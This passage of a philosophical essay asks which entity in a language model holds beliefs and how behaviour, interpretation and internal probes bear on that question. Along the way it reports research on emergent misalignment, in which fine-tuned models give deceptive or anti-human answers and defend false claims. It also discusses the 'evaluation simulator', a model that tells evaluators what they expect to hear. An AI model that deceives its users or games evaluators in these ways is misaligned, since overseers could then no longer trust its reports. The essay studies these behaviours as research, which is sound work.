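We rarely have to ask which entity holds a belief when the believer is a person, because a person's body, mind and motivations go together. *The Pando Problem* gives the example of Reinhold Messner reaching the summit of Everest. Nobody asks whether his body, his mind or his motivation to climb got there.

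### Weights, hardware and conversations

The simplest candidate is the model itself, meaning its weights. Training stores much of a model's knowledge there, which is why it names Paris as the capital of France in every conversation. But the weights don't change when a nurse pastes in a patient's record, so they can't form a new belief about the patient. Beckmann and Butlin report in *Where is the Mind?* (2026) that the philosopher David Chalmers rejects the model as the believer partly for this reason, and partly because models behave so differently in different contexts. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take an interpretationist approach in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), and agree that attributing one set of beliefs and desires to a model doesn't predict its behaviour well enough.

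Hardware is a worse candidate, because a provider may process one reply in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may serve many conversations at once.

The remaining candidate is the instance, a single run with its own context. Anything an instance learns stays within its conversation. Chalmers favours something close to this. In his abstract for the Simons Foundation's seminar *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes our conversational partners as virtual entities tied to "conversation-based memory threads". He attributes "quasi-beliefs" to them, setting aside whether these are beliefs in a deeper sense.

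When a provider switches to a different model halfway through a conversation, Chalmers counts one continuing thread, but Beckmann and Butlin count two minds. They point out that as a network processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them to process later ones. In one experiment, Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its activations already represented "rabbit" before it began the line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." If another model had taken over after "His hunger", it would have received the words but not those activations, and might have ended the line with "habit".

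The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that the lasting conversational partner is an illusion. Only the transcript and the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and he thinks that is too little for a mind to last through it. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, describe this position as treating the characters we talk to as projections in the user's mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the results a model stores from earlier tokens connect the steps far more richly. In Llama 3 70B, for example, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens.

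This dispute matters less to someone testing beliefs than it may seem. Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge that the same model can rebuild its stored results almost exactly from the transcript, and providers routinely have it do so when a conversation moves between servers. With the same weights and text, the model therefore tends to answer in the same ways, whether or not one mind has lasted throughout. An experimenter who restores both can keep testing what is, for her purposes, the same believer.

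### Personas

An instance can also change character. Beckmann and Butlin define a persona as a stable set of dispositions that we can recognise again and interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. The main one is the helpful assistant that developers train models to be. Another appears in *emergent misalignment*, where training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. After researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it gave violent, deceptive or anti-human answers to half of their test questions, while versions trained on secure code gave none. Chalmers calls a possible third persona "Aura". It emerges in long conversations where users encourage a model to explore its own experience, and it says it is conscious.

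Personas are good candidates for holding beliefs because they improve predictions. Goldstein and Lederman describe instances as wanting to be helpful, honest and harmless, and as having any further goals that the prompt gives them. This description wouldn't lead someone to expect the Aura persona, since users can reach it without asking for it. But someone who recognised Aura would know roughly what it would say next.

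Beckmann and Butlin develop this idea in two ways. On the *instance-persona* view, a conversation in which the assistant turns into Aura contains two minds, one after the other. On the *model-persona* view, a single Aura appears in every conversation that brings it out. If someone loses their account and then brings Aura back in a new conversation, it seems natural to say they have recovered the same companion.

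Both views have awkward consequences. When the assistant becomes Aura, Aura keeps everything said earlier in the conversation. This resembles the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker who kept his memories but whose character changed after an iron rod went through his brain. We usually regard him as the same man. On the model-persona view, if two users give Aura conflicting news in separate conversations, a single mind believes both a proposition and its opposite. Beckmann and Butlin think this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, since different experiences explain the difference. Even if they are right, an observer still has to record Aura's beliefs about the news separately for each conversation. A persona could be a single believer only about matters that don't depend on what its instances have read.

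The evidence that personas are distinct enough to count is also limited. Beckmann and Butlin rely on a study of 275 roles in three open models, in which a few dimensions captured much of the variation in the models' activations. They also ran a small experiment in which they took an Aura conversation and altered the results that the model had stored for its own earlier words, leaving the text unchanged. When asked "who are you?", the model called itself a ghost in the machine ten times out of ten before the change and a language model every time afterwards. So those stored results partly carried the persona forward, although in ordinary use they follow from the text and the weights.

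Murray Shanahan, of Google DeepMind, and colleagues argued in 2023 that we should understand chatbots through role play. A model playing Charles Darwin will say that an invisible aether carries light, but on this view nothing needs to hold that belief, just as an actor need not believe his lines. Beckmann and Butlin accept this for Darwin, whom they regard as a shallow role rather than a persona, but they think the assistant is less shallow.

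### Several lines of reasoning about one patient

Smolin and Wilder tried to measure how much of a belief belongs to the model and how much to the instance. They asked two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, to reason about how likely an event was, such as a patient having kidney disease, without asking for a number. They sampled five of these openings for each case, then continued from each opening five separate times, asking for a probability. Each of the three domains had 30 cases, so each model gave 750 answers per domain.

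Answers that shared an opening were more alike, and differences between openings typically accounted for about half of the variance in the probabilities for a given case. For example, suppose that half the openings about a patient lead to answers that average 20% and the other half to answers that average 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 points around each average. The variance between openings and the variance within them are then both 100, so the opening accounts for half the total.

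In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder sampled 20 openings per case and gave the models all 16 prompts after each one. They then predicted some answers from others, as in their main study. Predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when the evidence came from the same opening as the answers being predicted. But evidence from a different opening of the same case usually still helped.

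A nurse who wants to predict what her clinic's model will do in a conversation should rely mainly on what it has said in that conversation. If she has only a transcript of another conversation about the same patient, she can still learn something from it. She can treat the model as one believer if a rough prediction is enough, but she needs to know which instance she is dealing with to make a precise one.

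It is less clear whether the instances had different *beliefs*. They could have, even with the same information about the patient, because people also reach different conclusions when they think about the same evidence twice. But an instance might instead be keeping its answers consistent with text that it appears to have written. If its opening mentions "several worrying signs", a low probability would look odd, even if the model would otherwise have given one. The decisions don't settle this, because they came after the same text. One test would be to present the opening as another person's notes and ask the model to check them. If its answers moved just as much, it would seem to find the reasoning persuasive. If the effect disappeared, it had probably been keeping its answers consistent with what it appeared to have written.

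The 50% figure may also understate how much instances diverge, because the prompt asking for a probability told the model to reason again before answering. Five answers from one opening could therefore still follow five different lines of reasoning.

### When a conversation changes the answer

In the branching experiment, nobody was trying to influence the model. Suppose instead that the clinic's model first recommends a test for a patient, but advises against it after twenty turns with a nurse who insists the patient is healthy. The model may now believe the patient is less likely to be ill. It may believe the same as before but have changed its advice to please the nurse. Or it may have adopted the persona of a reassuring colleague, who would naturally say the patient is fine. The table shows what we would expect under each explanation if the experimenter varied the situation further.

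| Further variation | Changed belief | Changed goal | Different speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model fills in a form that the nurse will never see | No test | Test | No test, if it stays in the part |
| The experimenter keeps the text but asks the model to drop any role | No test | No test | Test |
| A new instance gets only the medical facts from the conversation | No test, if those facts changed the belief | Test | Test |

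Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured how much a model's stated answers change after a conversation with another model. They asked models about moral dilemmas and whether to comply with risky requests, had them debate another model for up to ten rounds, and then asked again. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated answers after a debate, and 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it by supplying information. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9% and 27.2%, respectively.

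The researchers also gave the models tasks in which choosing one tool or another implied a position. After debates, GPT-5's choices changed in 40.6% of cases and Claude's in 40.0%, so the models' actions changed as well as their statements. But GPT-5 changed its statements more often than its choices, and Claude did the opposite. GPT-5's statements changed early in the conversation, while its choices kept changing as the conversation grew longer. If a single revised belief had produced both, we would expect them to change together more closely.

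Whether to help with a risky request isn't a factual question, and most moral dilemmas aren't either, so a model that changes its answer may have changed its preferences, or its view of what its user wants, without changing any other belief about the world. The experimenters could test this by having the model bet on a fact that the moral answer depends on, such as how many people a policy would harm.

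In another part of the study, the models read long political texts without anyone arguing with them. Grok 4 then changed 27.2% of its answers to questions on topics such as gun control and abortion, and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. All the models' stated views tended to move towards the politics of what they had read. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its answers after doing its own web research, so chance variation probably explains little of the effect of reading.

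Geng and colleagues then blanked out the sentences most relevant to each question. On ten selected topics, Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts with 200 sentences removed. This would be surprising if the model were revising its beliefs because it had learned facts about gun control. The researchers suggest that the framing of the whole text was responsible, which would fit a model that had begun to write in the book's voice. However, a long book can give someone reasons for a view about guns without mentioning guns, and their method of finding relevant sentences would miss many of these. If the answers still changed when the book was replaced with a neutral summary of its arguments, the arguments would be a better explanation than the voice.

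### Changing who is speaking

A more direct test is to keep the topic the same and change the role the model plays. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma 3 27B by presenting scripts to it as its own earlier conversations. In one script, the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually declares itself a god. Gemma answered 77.8% of factual questions about the topic correctly before this script and none correctly after it, yet its score on general science questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

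The change was therefore specific to the subject. When the researchers instead told Gemma that it was "opposite day" and gave it some examples, its general science score fell to 11.8%. Gemma was following an instruction to give wrong answers, so the drop doesn't show that it had lost its beliefs about science. The chakra script contained no such instruction, so a change in belief is possible in that case.

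In another script, two copies of Gemma argued about whether they were conscious. Lampinen and colleagues had trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's activations whether an answer was true. The probe's classification of the same statements flipped back and forth as Gemma switched sides. An ordinary change of mind probably wouldn't reverse with every speaker, because each speaker had the whole argument so far in its context. Lampinen and colleagues, who include Shanahan, conclude that the model was playing roles and that its underlying beliefs hadn't changed.

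They also had the model appear to write a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and the probe's readings hardly changed. So the subject matter alone wasn't enough, and it seems to matter whether the model has been speaking as someone who holds the view. This doesn't settle whether the two debaters were two short-lived believers or one system reciting two parts. An experimenter could learn more by giving each debater a practical task. After the chakra conversation, for example, she might ask for help with a child's high fever. If the model recommended a doctor and never mentioned chakras, it would look much more like a system playing a part than one that had come to believe in chakras.

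In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave models similar tests after assigning them roles. The roles were ten historical figures and five general types of person from the past. For each role, they collected false claims that the person would have accepted, such as, for Darwin, that the aether exists. They wrote each claim into the conversation as the model's own words, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

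After training on 300 examples of each character's speech, Llama 3.3 70B answered questions about details such as its name and birthplace in character 98.4% of the time. But it defended only 14.2% of the characters' false beliefs when challenged, and reasoned consistently from 34.5% of them.

The model may have been portraying modest people who listen to experts. However, it defended 64.9% of the claims that the character would have accepted and that are still true today. The real Darwin could not have known which of his beliefs later science would reject. A model that mainly gives up those beliefs is using knowledge that the character lacks, so it is better to attribute the belief to the model than to "Darwin". The comparison is imperfect because people of the time may have been surer of the claims that turned out to be true, but one could match the claims for how firmly the character held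 them.

Sturgeon and colleagues found a stronger effect when they also trained Llama on a written description of each character's outlook and had it write reflections as that character. The model then defended 62.3% of the character's false beliefs and reasoned consistently from 70.1%. It also denied modern truths far more often than the original model did. This looks more like changed beliefs than acting, but the researchers left the prompt describing the character in place during testing. They could test whether the training had changed the model in general or only its portrayal of Darwin by removing the prompt and asking an everyday question that depends on the false claim, to see whether the model gives the modern answer.

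The last case was emergent misalignment, which the researchers produced by training Llama on bad medical advice. Without being assigned any character, the retrained model defended 56% of a range of false claims, including denials of historical atrocities, and reasoned consistently from 82%. The original model did so far less often. The training might have changed the model's beliefs, given it a wish to mislead people, or brought out a malicious character who has that wish. The model defended only 35% of ordinary truths, which is some reason to suspect a wish to mislead, because a sincere believer should defend those at least as readily. A useful further test would be a task in which the model could achieve something harmful only by relying on the truth. If it were lying, it would use the truth, but if it believed the falsehood, it would rely on that and fail.

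## Whether internal states decide what a system believes

Each test so far relies on finding a circumstance in which systems with different beliefs would act differently. But suppose two navigation assistants would give Ines the same answers to every question she could ask, in any wording and after any news about the bridge, yet work in completely different ways inside. Could one of them believe that the bridge is open while the other doesn't?

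On a behaviourist account, two systems that do and would do exactly the same things must have the same beliefs. Block gives the best-known argument against this. His 1981 paper defends "psychologism", the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. On this view, two such systems could differ so much that one is fully intelligent and the other not at all.

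### A machine that looks up every reply

Block argues against the idea that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people. He first states the idea in its strongest form. Because it defines intelligence as a capacity, it allows for intelligent people who are paralysed or who pretend to be stupid. It also avoids Chisholm's objection, because it is hard to see how any desire could enable an unintelligent system to respond intelligently to everything.

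Block then describes a machine that has the capacity without the intelligence. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. A huge team of programmers goes through them all and records every conversation in which one party's replies are sensible. To keep the replies convincing, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then works as follows:

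1. A person types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The person types C. The machine finds the recordings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.

The machine carries on like this until the hour is up. If Ines types in the traffic report and asks whether she can drive across the bridge, it finds a recording in which somebody typed exactly that and gives the programmers' reply. A different report would have led it to a different recording, so the machine would pass any test that works by changing the prompt, as long as the test fits into an hour.

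Block thinks this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we know his method, his games are no evidence that he is clever. Block says the machine would be just as unintelligent if its recordings had come about by a cosmic accident rather than from programmers, because its processing would be just as elementary.

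The same trick could produce a robot. If its eyes worked like film cameras, they could deliver only a finite number of picture sequences in a given time, so the programmers could record a suitable movement for each one.

Block wrote about intelligence because he thought earlier objections had already refuted behaviourism about belief. But his machine is also a problem for anyone who still defends that view. He holds that the machine has no mental states, in which case it doesn't believe anything about the bridge.

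### How large the table would be

Block starts from an estimate by the psychologist George Miller and colleagues that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. He supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. The number of possible conversations is then

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

The programmers could save space by storing only one reply to each thing the person might say, in a branching tree. The number of branches would then depend only on the person's 50 sentences, with 10¹⁵ options for each, which gives (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. By the usual estimate, the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ particles.

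Real language models are tiny by comparison. Frankish (2024) says in *What are large language models doing?* that they take up hundreds of gigabytes, which is room for fewer than 10¹² characters of text. A tree that covered just the first three things a person might say would need 10⁴⁵ branches. If a model replies sensibly to almost anything a person says in the third turn of a conversation, we can conclude without looking inside that it isn't using a complete table. It could still be using a great many overlapping rules of thumb.

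### Replies to Block

One reply is that a machine too big for the universe can't refute anything. Block answers that behaviourists were making a claim about what intelligence *is*, so a counterexample only has to be conceivable. This seems right, but if no such machine can exist, sensible replies to arbitrary questions are still excellent evidence of intelligence, even if they aren't what makes something intelligent.

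Another reply is that the machine can converse for only an hour, whereas what a system would do in all possible circumstances goes beyond any finite record. In the 61st minute the machine can't respond, while a person could go on talking about the bridge, so the two don't behave alike in every circumstance. Block points out that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted 500 years. A behaviourist might say that people would go on for ever if they had unlimited memory and never got bored. But that requires distinguishing a person's memory and motivation from the mechanisms that handle language, and those are facts about a person's internal workings.

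The limits of finite records do matter to an observer because she sees only one transcript, which a very small lookup table could reproduce. Block's machine has to be enormous because it must also contain replies to all the questions she didn't ask.

Dennett suggested amending the definition so that a system is intelligent only if it can produce sensible responses without exponential growth in the computation required. This excludes the table, but Block replies that it also gives up behaviourism, because it sets a condition on internal processing. He adds that the condition may not exclude enough. A computer that calculated the path of every particle in someone's body could imitate that person without exponential growth, but he thinks it would only be simulating the person's thoughts. He admits that he hasn't fully argued for this claim, which is much less obvious than his verdict on the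 table.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later article, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its processing. If so, a behaviourist can agree with Block that the machine lacks intelligence but reject his conclusion. One could try to support this by noting that the programmers finished their recordings before today, so the machine can't tell Ines about this morning's traffic unless she types it in. Block answers a similar point by saying that someone cut off from the news for 25 years can still be intelligent. Moreover, his robot would respond to whatever it saw at the bridge.

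Even if Block is right, he has ruled out only some kinds of processing. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose psychology works quite differently from ours. He says it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He thinks intelligence needs some "richness" of processing but doesn't say what that is, so his argument gives us a reason to look inside a language model but no description of what to look for.

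### Superficialism

Schwitzgebel would accept much of what Block rejects. Superficialism about a property is the view that whether something has it depends entirely on facts that are fairly easy to observe. He points out that a purely behavioural superficialism about belief implies that even a lump of balsa wood could believe that plaid dungarees are hideous, if it would always act like someone who does. On his own dispositional account, belief also depends on conscious experiences and changes in thought, but not on brain states or the details of the system's architecture.

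He defends this by imagining an alien whose insides are as different from ours as possible, but who recoils from an advertisement for plaid dungarees, would buy a pair only as a joke, and thinks less of anyone who wears them. Most of us would say the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous. If someone had insides very like ours but none of these tendencies, we would say they didn't believe it.

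He also argues that it would be impractical to keep the word "belief" for people with the usual architecture. If we said that Jordan, who has a different one, only "schmelieves" that the dungarees are hideous, we would soon want a third word for what Jordan has in common with believers. That word would be the most useful of the three, because we ask what people believe in order to know what they will do, feel and conclude.

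However, the alien example doesn't settle Block's case, because the alien *feels* horror, and our willingness to call it a believer may depend on that. Schwitzgebel accepts that intuitions probably differ about a being that acts like a believer but has no conscious experience.

He uses the term belief* for such systems. To believe* a proposition, a language model would have to state it consistently when asked and often when it was relevant to something else, and rarely deny it or claim not to know. The model would also have to draw obvious conclusions from the proposition when they mattered, or enter a state that made it more likely to state them later. These tendencies would have to be fairly stable unless the model met contrary evidence. Block's machine seems to meet every condition, since moving to a different part of the table can change what it is likely to say later.

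Schwitzgebel questioned the models available in March 2025 and found that their answers were mostly not stable enough to credit them with beliefs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, said in a single answer that the element two places to the right of manganese was iron and then that it was cobalt. He thought that models were already stable enough about widely known facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that the best models have become more stable since.

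He expects that people will find it unavoidable to describe robots as having beliefs. Suppose someone moves a patient's pills out of a drawer while a nursing robot is out of the room. The robot later goes to the drawer, tells people that the pills are in it, and asks whether anybody has moved them. We would naturally say that the robot thought the pills were there. Whether a behaviourist would say that a model that only produces text has beliefs depends on which behaviour counts. If belief requires bodily action in the world we share, such a model can never believe anything.

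### The thermostat and two kinds of interpretationism

Interpretationists also disagree among themselves about whether behaviour is enough. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use a distinction from the philosopher William Child. *Pure* interpretationism holds that something has certain beliefs if we can suitably interpret it as having them. *Supplemented* interpretationism requires some further background condition to be met as well.

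If successful prediction were enough for belief, a thermostat would believe that the room is too cold and want it warmer. Simple devices like this are the main reason for adding a further condition. Dennett requires that treating something as a believer work better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. This condition also excludes his example of a lectern.

Frankish, who follows Dennett, thinks that language models easily meet this condition. He asked ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, where the novelist Balzac got married, and it named Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then said that Balzac wasn't in Rome on his wedding day, and that a fan called Sally who wanted to visit the town where he married should go to Berdychiv. Knowing that the developers built the system to give appropriate replies wouldn't tell anyone which town it would send Sally to. Attributing a belief does. (The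 belief wasn't very stable, because on another trial the model said Paris.)

He thinks a language model has millions of beliefs but only one basic desire, which is to play a "chat game" whose aim is to produce replies that are cooperative by human standards. On his view, the model has no needs, so we have no reason to think it wants to inform or comfort anyone.

Whether an interpretationist counts Block's machine as a believer depends on which condition they add. Someone who could consult the machine's table would predict every reply exactly, without mentioning beliefs. But nobody could search 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, so in practice Dennett's comparison still favours treating the machine as a believer. His other condition, about exponential growth, counts against doing so.

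Frankish also considers a rival interpretation of the Balzac conversation, in which the model has beliefs only about words, such as that "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" is a good sentence to use in the game. He suspects both interpretations would predict the same replies, in which case he would treat them as two ways of saying the same thing. A representationalist would want to know whether the model's internal states stand for a town or only for a string of words.

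### What representationalists look for

Representationalists need not credit Block's machine with the belief that the bridge is open, because they require an internal state that the system uses whenever the bridge matters. The machine's tapes contain the sentence "the bridge is open" an enormous number of times, but each copy affects only one conversation. If someone erased a copy, the machine would go on recommending the bridge in every other conversation.

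Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions that philosophers have set for a state to represent something. The state must carry information about the thing, affect what the system does, take part in recognisable reasoning, have a structure that mirrors the thing's, and result from selection. They argue that language models have states that meet all five.

Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is a small language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without ever describing the board or the rules. By using probes on the model's activations, the researchers could tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they edited the activations to change a square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. As evidence of structure, Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment in which GPT-3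 saw only examples of how names for shades of red correspond to numerical colour codes, and could then work out the codes for blues. They compare training to natural selection because training keeps the weights that reduce errors. Unlike mutations, the changes to the weights aren't random, but they think this makes no difference.

They also answer a charge similar to Block's, that language models merely memorise answers. In one experiment, researchers trained a small network on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. At first it got every sum in its training data right but did badly on new ones, and this behaviour was enough to show that it was memorising. After much more training it was accurate on new sums as well, because it had learned a general method that amounts to moving round a circle, and the memorised answers had disappeared.

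A complete table wouldn't be enough. A 12-hour clock has only 144 sums, so one calculator could store all the answers, another could work them out by moving round a circle, and they would agree on every sum. Unlike Block's pair, this one is easy to build. Only the second calculator has a structure that mirrors the order of the hours. But it isn't obvious that it *believes* that 9 + 5 = 2 any more than the first does, so a good representation doesn't seem to be enough for belief.

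Goldstein and Levinstein agree that representation isn't enough. They say nearly every theory of belief also involves dispositions to act, and that the evidence for such dispositions is mixed. Agents that write software divide a goal into steps, test their code and change their plans when something fails. This behaviour is easy to describe in terms of what the agents believe about the code. But users set their goals, the agents Goldstein and Levinstein discuss start each session afresh, and training may have given them competing tendencies.

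The most serious worry is that models' behaviour is so unstable when a prompt changes. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two possible answers. Each instance of a model might be a separate believer, or a model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and often say things it doesn't believe. They conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether the models have robust dispositions to act. They expect representationalists to settle the matter more easily than interpretationists, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model.

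### Explaining belief away

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine arguments that we already know enough about the insides of language models to rule out belief, since a model is "just multiplying matrices" or "just predicting the next word". They say that such an explanation makes belief superfluous only if it both competes with the explanation in terms of belief, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and is the better explanation.

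Explaining an AI system's output as matrix multiplication doesn't seem to rule out explaining it by the system's beliefs. Neurons firing in Ines's brain explain why she turns left, and so does her belief that the bridge is open. The matrix explanation also seems uninformative, because it fits any output and so doesn't help predict a particular one. Next-word prediction has similar problems as an explanation. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" means predicting a word, but it is also a task in logic.

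A more specific debunking explanation can succeed. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that training on human descriptions of experience plausibly explains why models say they have experiences, and that this explanation competes with the explanation that they are conscious. If so, a model's claim to be surprised by a closed bridge is poor evidence that it has the conscious part of what Schwitzgebel means by belief. Saying that a machine looks up its replies in a specified table would be another strong debunking explanation, because it predicts every word the machine will type.

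Other debunking arguments rely on failures. If a model does well on some tasks but badly on others that need the same ability, perhaps it never had that ability. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that failures can have other causes. Models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as letters, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People often answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, even though they know the Ark was Noah's.

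They defend modest inflationism, on which our everyday habit of attributing beliefs to language models is reasonable unless something defeats it. The position covers only states that we can understand in undemanding terms, which include belief but not consciousness. "F-belief", named after Fodor, is one such state, and it requires only an internal state that has the right content and affects behaviour roughly as beliefs do. They think that F-belief is a genuine mental state even if human belief involves more. Even if this just gives the word "belief" a weaker meaning, as a sceptic may reply, that meaning still excludes Block's machine, which could have belief* but not F-belief.

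### What could change each verdict

The table applies these positions to Block's machine and to the clinic's model when it behaves as if it believes a patient is ill.

| Position | Does Block's machine believe that the bridge is open? | What discovery inside the clinic's model would change the verdict on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pure interpretationism | Yes | None |
| Interpretationism with Dennett's comparison | Yes, while nobody can use the table to predict it | A simple mechanism that predicts its answers at least as well as beliefs do |
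| Schwitzgebel's superficialism | Only partly, if it isn't conscious | Good evidence about whether it is conscious, but nothing about its architecture as such |
| Block's psychologism | No | That it works by looking up replies, or by something equally crude |
| Representationalism | No | That no state representing the illness guides both its statements and its decisions |
| Modest inflationism | It has no F-belief | That no internal state meets the conditions for F-belief, or that a specific mechanism explains its answers better |

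The clinic's model couldn't work from a complete table, but it could work from many separate rules. Goldstein and Levinstein mention researchers who think the Othello model chooses its moves by applying thousands of separate rules to its representation of the board. Suppose the clinic's model had thousands of rules linking particular symptoms to particular replies, and no state that represented the illness. If it still behaved exactly like a believer in every circumstance, a pure interpretationist would say it believed the patient was ill, and a representationalist would say it didn't. Block's argument wouldn't settle the disagreement, because he never says how rich the processing has to be.

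## What measuring internal states adds to behavioural evidence

Even someone who thinks that behaviour determines belief may want to look inside a system, because the behaviour that would reveal a belief may occur only where nobody can check it. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model trained to say whether pieces of code are correct. A human engineer marks its answers, always correctly during training. The model could be learning to report whether the code works or whether the engineer would think it works, and it would get full marks either way. Its answers would differ only on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to find.

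Friedl and colleagues use the term *evaluation simulator* for a system that gives the answer its evaluator would give. Suppose an engineer is evaluating a model, and the model calls some faulty code correct. If the model is honest, it has missed the fault and believes the code works. If it is an evaluation simulator, it may have found the fault and expected the engineer to miss it.

### What checked answers can't guarantee

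Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a system with enough ability and information is honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a good way to get honest ones when developers can check the answers. They can't reward true answers to questions they can't check, and the paper's impossibility theorem applies to those questions.

The theorem assumes that training rewards the system for matching its evaluator's best guess, and that the evaluator is always right in training but sometimes wrong elsewhere. It also assumes that the training method is *indifferent* between capable systems, meaning that, as far as the developers know, it could produce any system that gives the best answers in every training condition. Under these assumptions, the method may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

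The proof compares two goals, telling the truth and agreeing with the evaluator. The evaluator is always right in training, so both goals lead to the same answers there. A system whose only goal is to agree with the evaluator therefore answers perfectly, and an indifferent method has no basis for rejecting it. When the evaluator later makes a mistake, the system repeats it.

The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is. Real training methods find some solutions more easily than others, and learning to judge code may well be easier than also learning to predict an engineer's oversights. But developers who rely on that difference need some evidence for it beyond the marks.

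The result is stronger if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training. Suppose the engineer always passes code that fails only in leap years. To get the highest score, a capable model must call this code correct while believing it isn't. Friedl and colleagues prove that every system that answers optimally here is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect, because the system can't learn to predict them.

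Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. Without this assumption, it might be unclear what an honest answer would be. The most important assumption here is that training depends only on what the system does.

An observer could still try a behavioural test that wasn't part of the training, such as showing the model the same code and saying that a more skilled engineer will check it. An evaluation simulator should change its answer if it thinks the new engineer will find the fault, while an honest system shouldn't. But this works only if the model believes her. Otherwise, she still has to predict its behaviour in new conditions from its behaviour in known ones. Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers could also use methods that read a model's internal states.

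### How a probe works

The most common method is to train a probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, start with statements that they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France." They run each statement through a model and record the activations at the final full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, this gives 4,096 numbers per statement. They subtract the average over all the statements, and call the resulting list *h*. The probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is true is

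σ(*w* · *h*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *w* is a list of 4,096 weights, and *w* · *h* means multiplying each weight by the matching activation and adding up the results. Training adjusts the weights until true statements get high estimates and false ones get low estimates.

Suppose a layer had only two activations and training produced the weights (1, 0.5). A statement with activations (2, −1) would have a weighted sum of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and an estimate of σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82. A statement with activations (−1, −2) would have a weighted sum of −2 and an estimate of σ(−2) ≈ 0.12. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and statements further along it get higher estimates. Researchers call this a truth direction.

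The researchers train the probe on labels that record which statements are true, not which ones the model believes. The probe's estimate is therefore a prediction of the truth, not the model's degree of belief, and it can be based on anything useful in the activations, which may or may not be a belief.

A probe can seem to detect truth but fail on negated sentences. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported accurate probes for true and false statements. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann noticed that the data included sentences like "Penguins can fly" but no negations like "Penguins cannot fly". *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) reports that when they added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. Accuracy fell this far even when the probes had some training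 on other negated sentences.

Poulis and colleagues found that how well a probe works depends greatly on the layer it is trained on. They scored probes by how often a randomly chosen true statement ranked above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama, probes trained on sentences like "Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on similar sentences but scored close to 0 on negated ones. They consistently ranked false negations above true ones, as if they were detecting whether the city and country matched rather than whether the sentence was true. Probes trained the same way in the middle layers worked well on negations. The failure in the early layers was therefore partly due to probing the model before it had finished processing the sentence.

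Truth directions were reliable mainly for facts that a model can recall, and were unreliable when it had to compute and store intermediate results, as in sums with several steps. Telling the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the direction, sometimes improving it.

### Probes and activation readers in 2026

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind, and the probes generally worked well on the other kinds.

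This result is impressive, but a probe that works for both fictional truths and facts such as the boiling point of water may be detecting whether a statement is right for its context rather than whether the model believes it about the world. For example, one of the fictional truths was "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". A model could represent this as true in *The Lord of the Rings* without believing that Frodo existed.

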